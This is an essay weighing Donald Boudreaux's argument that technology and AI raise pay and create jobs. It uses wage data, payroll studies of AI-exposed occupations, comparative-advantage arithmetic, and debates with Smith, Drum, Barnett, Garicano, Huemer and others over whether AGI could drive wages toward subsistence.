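
If the mechanism works, half a century of computers and industrial robots should have raised American pay. In a comment on Econlib (2017), Boudreaux said that pay is closely tied to productivity (output per hour of work) in both theory and practice. He said the theory assumes no significant restrictions on workers' ability to change jobs, employers' ability to recruit, or bargaining between them. He thought these assumptions usually fit reality reasonably well.

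The Economic Policy Institute disputes this. It reports that since 1979, only the best-paid tenth of workers have seen their wages grow at close to the rate of productivity. Changing jobs means a new commute, new child care and perhaps a new health plan, and an employer who knows this can pay less than full competition would require. The institute also blames policy, including weaker protection for unions and long stretches without an increase in the federal minimum wage.

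Whether ordinary pay has grown at all depends on how one measures it. Griswold (2020), in *Fail or Flourish*, a study for Boudreaux's own Mercatus Center, collects the main measures:

| Measure, after inflation | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly wage, using the consumer price index | 1973–2018 | none |
| Average hourly wage, using the consumption price index | 1975–2015 | +24% |
| Average hourly wages plus benefits | 1973–2018 | +51% |
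| Median household income | 1973–2018 | +19% |
| Median household income, adjusted for household size and using the consumption price index | about 50 years | +50% |

Griswold prefers the consumption price index because the consumer index makes too little allowance for new products and for shoppers who switch to cheaper goods. That seems reasonable, and using it turns stagnation into slow growth of about half a percent a year. The 51 percent figure is harder to interpret. It is an average, so large raises at the top pull it up, and it doesn't address the institute's complaint about typical workers. It also counts health insurance, and a reader calling himself JFA told Boudreaux on Econlib that workers may not value a dollar of subsidized insurance at a full dollar, and that medical prices have risen differently from others. Household income rose partly because more women took jobs, which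 Griswold acknowledges left some families with less leisure.

The two sides agree about technology more than one would expect. Griswold points out that the standard wage measure fell 16 percent from 1973 to 1995 and then rose 19 percent by 2018, as the internet spread. The institute also describes the late 1990s as a time of both fast technical change and healthy raises, and it thinks typical pay since 1979 would have grown even less, or shrunk, without new technology. So the evidence favors Boudreaux's view that technology raises pay, but it gives much less support to the idea that typical workers get raises in line with what they produce.

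These averages don't describe the worker who lost her job to the machine. Suppose a shirt worker's next job pays $18 an hour instead of $20. Over a 2,000-hour year, she loses $4,000. Cheaper shirts save her $8 each, so she would have to buy 500 a year to break even. Automation in other industries also lowers the prices she pays, and over a lifetime those savings may outweigh her loss, but the machine that replaced her has made her poorer. Griswold concedes that a significant minority of Americans have lost their jobs, seen their wages fall or failed to find work at all, and he wants policy to help them without slowing the changes that benefit the rest. Workers who lose jobs to technology search longer for new ones and accept lower earnings, according to Goldman Sachs research that Brunner (2026) cites in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*.

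### Where AI has moved workers so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to study AI and employment. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 through June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. They saw no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

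Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. From a starting level of 100, employment in the exposed occupations fell to 89 instead of rising to 110, which is the 19 percent gap that made headlines. The gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines came in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where AI mainly helps people work.

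On Boudreaux's account, young people who weren't hired in exposed occupations should find work elsewhere. Some apparently did, since employment of young workers grew in less exposed occupations. But those gains did not fully make up for the missing jobs at the firms in the sample, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was still about 2 percent lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had grown.

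AI may not be the cause, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is larger in their sample than in national surveys. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the research from Stanford's SIEPR, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal add that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates went up in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT. They find AI a more plausible cause from 2024 onward, when the models were better and more firms used them. They calculate that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

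In *AI, Output, and Employment*, the economists Johnston and Makridis (2026) studied whole industries, so their results include new firms. Their data cover nearly all American employers from 2017 to 2024. The oil business in Texas employs more programmers than the oil business in Oklahoma, so it is more exposed to AI. They used many such differences to separate the effects of AI from other changes in a state or industry. One standard deviation more exposure, a typical-sized difference between local industries, was associated with 7 percent more output. Employment rose 4 percent where AI needs a human collaborator and didn't change significantly where it can work alone.

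In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston report that output rose 10 percent and total wages rose 4.8 percent. Wages normally make up about 60 percent of output, so workers got about 29 cents of each extra dollar, or about 41 cents using the 7 percent figure. Both amounts are well below the usual 60 cents. Workers in these industries gained, but owners gained far more. Makridis and Johnston don't know whether competition will eventually take those profits away, and Boudreaux relies on this to bring prices down.

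They also found that employment grew mainly in states where workers had changed jobs often before AI arrived, and that the effect was about zero in states with low turnover. This fits Boudreaux's view that workers must be free to move, but it also makes the long decline in American job-changing a bigger problem for his case. One reason for caution is that the gains began in 2021, when the available tools were early versions of GitHub's coding assistant and some marketing software. It is hard to believe that these tools alone raised output so much so soon.

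The Economist gives the most optimistic estimate, crediting AI with about one million new American jobs. Subtracting the some 200,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since mid-2023 leaves about 800,000. Roughly 320,000 of the new jobs are in industries that build and equip data centers, and about 730,000 are in professions such as engineering and data science. In both cases The Economist counted jobs above the general trend and acknowledged that AI didn't create them all. The net figure also leaves out reduced hiring, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think accounts for most of the adjustment. The magazine judged that the new jobs more than offset weaker hiring in back offices, but 800,000 is best treated as a rough upper figure. Its pay data are more solid. In the year to June 2026, average hourly earnings rose nearly 8 percent among electrical contractors and more than 13 percent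 in electrical-equipment manufacturing, as one would expect when money moves into fields that are short of workers.

### The argument about speed

In the shirt example, the buyer's $400 creates jobs at once. In reality, someone has to notice the demand, start a business and train the staff, while a firm can install software in a week. In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers that included sixteen Nobel laureates published "We Must Act Now", a statement based on this worry. They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing risks including large-scale job losses and opportunities including major gains in living standards. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only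 a few years to adapt to AI.

Nine years earlier, a reader named Tom DeMeo had raised the point with David Henderson, an economist on Boudreaux's side. Henderson had argued on Econlib that the number of jobs held by men grew as tens of millions of women entered the American workforce after 1950. DeMeo asked what would have happened if all those women had arrived within six months.

Boudreaux's colleagues Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok signed the statement, but other free-market economists objected. In *This is something*, Henderson criticized "politician's logic", a joke from the sitcom *Yes Minister*: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. In FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), Mani Basharzad complained that every prediction in the statement rests on the word "could". He quoted the Stanford economist John Cochrane: "You see AI everywhere, except in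 productivity and labor statistics." Basharzad saw no market failure for governments to correct and blamed Britain's high youth joblessness on payroll taxes, sickness benefits and minimum wages. He wants governments to wait for clear evidence of widespread harm, because rules written in advance could protect big companies and keep new ones out.

Cochrane's line adapts one that Robert Solow wrote about computers in 1987, and the gains from computers did appear in the productivity figures about a decade later. The lack of a visible effect in the 2026 statistics is good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. It doesn't show how quickly employers will replace people with much more capable systems, which is what worries the signatories. The signatories don't estimate how fast displacement would have to be to outpace new hiring, so it is difficult to say how much preparation would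 be enough.

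## Unlimited wants and machines that can do any job

A slower transition helps displaced workers only if there are jobs at the end of it. In his three letters on AI from 2025 and 2026, Boudreaux argues that there always will be, because jobs exist to satisfy wants and people never run out of wants. In October 2025, he wrote that technology could end employment only by satisfying every human want, fully and forever. He described that outcome as heaven on earth, where nobody needs a job because everyone is infinitely wealthy, and regretted that it isn't coming. In February 2026, he compared predictions of mass unemployment with British hand-weavers' warnings about power looms 200 years ago.

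Boudreaux made this argument in August 2025, in a reply to a reader worried about lost incomes. He argued that if AI produces the abundance of goods the reader expected, prices will fall to zero and nobody will need an income. If it doesn't, some wants will remain unmet, and entrepreneurs will hire people to meet them. He was sure the second outcome would happen, but thought the reader had no reason to worry in either case.

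### From unmet wants to jobs

An unmet want doesn't automatically create a job for a person. Suppose a family wants a second bathroom. A plumber gets the work only if she charges less than a machine would cost, or if the family would rather hire a person. Otherwise a machine builds the bathroom, and if the family then wants a swimming pool, a machine can dig that too. So Boudreaux also needs the premise that people can satisfy some wants at a price that leads buyers to choose them over machines.

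Boudreaux comes close to saying that some wants require a human being. In October he wrote of demands that people can meet only by dealing with other people, and in February he limited his claim to wants that machines "cannot fully satisfy". But machines might fall short because nobody has built enough of them, and then the cheapest remedy may be to build more. His conclusion would be safer if some wants did require a human being, but he doesn't argue for that in the letters.

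Kevin Drum, who had mocked the 41-day comparison, denies the premise. In Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, he argues that the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle and still needed brains to run things. True AI could by definition do anything a brain can, so it could also do any new job, better and more cheaply. He adds that the Industrial Revolution is a sample of one. Drum is right that true AI could do the new jobs too, but it doesn't follow from the definition that it would do them more cheaply. One of his readers pointed out that paying a janitor $35,000 a year costs far less than building a robot that can climb stairs and navigate a rearranged office.

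The August dilemma also leaves out the case where prices fall but some people still earn too little to buy necessities. Prices fall toward the cost of production, which stays above zero as long as land, energy or materials are scarce. Suppose AI cuts the price of a week's groceries from $100 to $5. Scarcity hasn't ended, so people still need incomes. Someone whose labor earns $3 a week, and who owns nothing, can't buy the groceries. She has plenty of unmet wants, but entrepreneurs respond to wants that people can pay to satisfy. A reader named Jerry Brown raised a similar problem with Henderson on Econlib, arguing that there may be unlimited work to do but not unlimited work that is profitable and also pays a decent living.

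### Comparative advantage, with numbers

Economists often try to fill this gap with comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up the least of other goods to make it, even if someone else makes everything faster. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour to run and people can build an unlimited number of them.

| One hour's work | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
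| Reports, if it all goes to reports | 10 | 1 |
| Meals, if it all goes to meals | 20 | 5 |
| Reports given up for each meal | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer reports for each meal she cooks, so she has the comparative advantage in meals. A machine-made report costs 10 cents and a machine-made meal costs 5 cents. She can't charge more than these amounts, so she chooses to cook, which earns her at most 25 cents an hour, rather than write reports for at most 10 cents an hour.

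Her 25 cents an hour buys five meals, as many as she could have made alone. It also buys two and a half reports, while alone she could have written only one, so she gains from trade if she wants reports. This supports the claim that people will still find work, but it doesn't show that they will be richer. Suppose that before the machine she sold meals for $4 each and earned $20 an hour. An hour's work bought five meals then, as it does now, but a $20 room used to take one hour's pay and now takes 80 hours' pay.

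Even the five meals aren't guaranteed, because the example treats her kitchen, ingredients and fuel as free. If the owners of AI bid up the price of land and energy, her costs rise. The machine's costs rise too, but by less if it uses less land and energy per meal. Suppose her ingredients and kitchen cost 8 cents a meal while the machine's meals sell for 7. She would lose a cent on every meal and do better to stop cooking.

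The economics writer Noah Smith makes a stronger case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) by supposing that machines are scarce. AI needs computing power and people don't, so a limit on computing power limits only AI. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200. But using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to hire the human.

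A scarcity of machines changes the cook's position a great deal. Suppose there are so few machines, and so many buyers of reports, that an hour of machine time rents for $200. Reports then cost $20 each and machine-made meals cost $10, so she can earn up to $50 an hour. That still buys only five meals, but it is enough for the room if the room still costs $20.

Drum answered in another post on Jabberwocking. He expects computing power to grow until every human task would need only a tiny fraction of it, and he doubts that people would accept lives of drudgery to free up the last 0.01 percent for something better. He grants that, technically, the size of the fraction doesn't matter. The value of the least valuable job that anyone still gives to AI does matter. If people build so many machines that the next hour of machine time is worth only $1, the cook is back to 25 cents, however valuable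 AI's best work has become.

Smith doesn't think good wages are certain. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that good wages depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people, and he favored laws to keep data centers from taking too much land and energy. He also thought such laws might be unnecessary, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which may keep computing power scarce.

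### Could people go the way of horses?

Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something too, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell 97 percent, from about 26.5 million in 1915 to about 700,000 a century later. The economic historian DeLong quotes these figures from the journalist Annie Lowrey in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. Demand for coal held up better for a long time after the steam engine arrived because of Jevons' paradox. DeLong expects workers whom AI makes more productive to resemble coal in the short and medium run, though he thinks any particular set of tasks could eventually be displaced as horses were.

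*What about the horses*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives several reasons why people will fare better than horses did. People can use new tools, while horses can't drive tractors. People also own the machines and can spend the proceeds on one another's work. And engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, while AI may be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists. When the margins differ, more AI lets people specialize and produce more. The essay concedes that the price of what they produce may fall faster than their output rises. In the example above, the cook still earns 25 cents, even though the machine is ten times as good as she is at reports and only four times as good at meals. A commenter on the essay pointed out that horses also did well for a while after the railroads arrived, so a few good years for workers wouldn't prove that they will fare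 better.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model to work out what happens when AI can replace people in every task, including new ones. This is what he means by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Output is

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AGI counts as labor, so building more of it is like adding workers. If labor and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 10⁻ᶜ. With an exponent of 0.1 on land, that means a fall of about 21 percent, and technology would have to improve by 26 percent to make up for it.

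Technology has more than made up for it over the past two centuries, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. Those odds don't come from the model, and the first depends mainly on how soon AGI arrives.

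In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) asks what would have to be true for machines to replace human workers as they replaced horses. He treats work as a supply of tasks, meaning problems somebody would pay to have solved, and compares that supply with the computing power available to work on them.

| Computing power | Who has work | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
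| Scarce | Everyone | Owners of computing power, and people who save it or solve what AI can't |
| Abundant, and AI can work alone | Only people who know more than the AI | Owners of the tasks |
| Abundant, but every task needs a person | Everyone | Workers, at more equal wages |

He finds that most workers become redundant only if three conditions hold at once: AI can work alone, there is more computing power than tasks, and creating new tasks costs too much. The last condition is the most relevant to Boudreaux, who relies on entrepreneurs to turn wants into work. Suppose AI solves 80 percent of the tasks it is given and each solution is worth $100, so the average task brings in $80. If it costs $30 to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, with the right data and a way to check the result, entrepreneurs will keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce. Computing power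 then earns the remaining $50 per task, and people's work has value because it saves computing power. If creating a task costs $80 or more, entrepreneurs stop, and AI takes over the tasks that already exist.

This supports Boudreaux better than the claim about wants alone, because it explains how entrepreneurs could keep people in work even if AI can work without them. But Garicano proves only that wages stay above zero. If the margin were 50 cents instead of $50, the computing power a worker saved would be worth very little. His example of radiology fits the last row of the table. AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand for radiologists has reached a record high, because unusual cases and legal liability keep a person involved. That could change if hospitals and courts came to trust AI to work alone.

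### Is a robot like one more worker?

Boudreaux has a separate answer for people who fear machines that can do everything a person can. He compares each new worker to a human-like robot. In the July 2017 letter, he applied this comparison to two centuries of population growth, which had caused no permanent rise in unemployment. In December 2019, he was confident for this reason that human-like robots wouldn't cause one either.

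The record he relies on is accurate. Unemployment was 5.3 percent in 1950 and 4.5 percent in April 2017, though the workforce had more than doubled. Henderson similarly notes that between 1950 and 2015, employment rose from 18.4 million to 78 million among women and from 43.8 million to 84.4 million among men. His readers replied that the population had also doubled, and that the share of men aged 25 to 54 who were in the labor force had fallen from 98 to 88 percent.

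Human workers, unlike robots, are also customers, and their numbers grow slowly. The American workforce grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 1950 and 2017, which gave businesses time to build workplaces for the new workers. One commenter on *What about the horses* estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes.

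People also can't work for less than it costs to stay alive. In an economy with only human workers, wages below subsistence eventually shrink the workforce, which pushes wages back up. Barnett points out that AGI would remove even this grim floor. Machines could keep working at any wage that covered their energy, and that might be less than a person needs for food.

Borjas and Freeman (2019), in *From Immigrants to Robots*, come close to testing the comparison. Using data on robot shipments from 1996 to 2016, mainly to manufacturing industries, they estimated that one more robot reduced an industry's employment and wages about as much as two or three more workers would, and far more than one more immigrant would. Their estimate doesn't refute Boudreaux's claim about total employment, because displaced workers may have found jobs in other industries. Borjas and Freeman also thought there had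 been too few robots to affect pay or jobs much, but that continued exponential growth could disrupt job markets.

Boudreaux conceded in his April 2017 letter on Cafe Hayek that some differences between robots and people might justify anxiety, but he didn't say which. He thought most of the fear came from the lump-of-labor fallacy.

Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on AI safety, also rejects the fallacy but reaches a very different conclusion. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he argues that economists go wrong by treating AGI as capital, like an injection-molding machine, when it could start companies, do research and learn new skills. If useful work is unlimited, so is the work available to AGI. Each unit of AGI also gets cheaper as companies build more, because manufacturers learn from experience. Byrnes concludes that the market for AGI would never settle at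 a stable price and that AGI would keep building more AGI. His precedent is humanity, which grew from a few thousand people to 8 billion without running out of things to do.

Boudreaux's premise of unlimited wants works against him because it gives people a reason to build machines without limit, while Smith's hopeful case requires machines to stay scarce. Byrnes may underestimate the chip and electricity shortages that would slow such growth, as one commenter told him, but slower growth wouldn't necessarily keep machines scarce enough to protect wages. Byrnes also objects that economics courses teach people to think about trade and forget about theft. Comparative advantage doesn't protect people from a more powerful party that may prefer to take what they have.

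### Trading without the robots

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a view much like Boudreaux's in Fake Nous' *In Praise of Job Destruction*. He imagines that Sam Altman and Elon Musk own all the robots and share nothing, and asks why everyone else couldn't carry on as before, with farmers trading hand-picked fruit for clothes that textile workers make by hand. Nobody could stop them, and if the robot owners want nothing that other people make, those people lose only a trading partner.

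That is a good reply to the idea that robots would make human work pointless. But robot owners would still want land and energy. A farmer who owns her orchard could keep picking fruit or sell the land at a high price, but one who rents could lose it to a data center. And if Huemer is right, people without robots end up about as well off as before, not richer as Boudreaux claims.

Huemer also argues that robots can replace farm workers only if ordinary people can afford what the robot farms sell. *Robots Are Us*, a 2017 paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, models an economy in which this need for customers doesn't protect anyone. Smart machines gradually shrink their own customer base, so more supply eventually means less demand, and later generations become poorer unless there is carefully targeted redistribution. Byrnes points out that an economy can also run on spending on ambitious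 projects, such as the $2 billion a year Jeff Bezos puts into his rocket company. Robot factories could therefore keep building rockets even if robot farms lost their poorer customers.

Work that buyers want a person to do is a more promising source of jobs. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He expects people to spend more of their income on it as AI makes other goods cheap. In one of his experiments, people bid on art prints, and making a print exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made the art but only 21 percent if AI had. He reports that Starbucks has been reversing some of its automation and hiring more baristas per store after deciding that hospitality brought customers back.

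This supplies the premise that Boudreaux's letters lack, because a machine can't undercut a person if being human is part of the product. The evidence is still thin. Bidders on art prints may care more about human involvement than patients would if an AI nurse were cheaper and available at all hours. Rich households spend heavily on restaurants and schooling today, but machines mostly don't offer a good alternative. Imas doesn't claim that workers' share of total income will hold up, and he worries about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds a comparison with horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than when horses pulled plows.

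### Who owns the machines?

Low wages don't have to mean poverty. Barnett says he is predicting wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. If an hour of machine time rents for $200 and costs $1 to run, someone who owns a twentieth of one machine receives about $10 an hour without working, while a person with no share has only her wage.

Shares in machines would be less useful if machines became abundant. Once competition drives the rent down to the $1 running cost, the same one-twentieth share earns nothing. The income goes instead to whoever owns what is still scarce, which is land and energy in Barnett's account and the tasks themselves in Garicano's. So giving everyone a robot, as one of Huemer's readers suggested, would protect people only while robots were scarce, when wages would probably be holding up anyway. Smith also raises the possibility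 that AI systems might come to own themselves, in which case the profits might not go to people at all.

In his letters, Boudreaux moves directly from abundance to a world where everyone is infinitely wealthy. If every price were zero, it wouldn't matter who owned the machines. But at any price above zero, a person whose labor is worth little needs some other claim on what the machines produce, and neither unlimited wants nor comparative advantage provides one.
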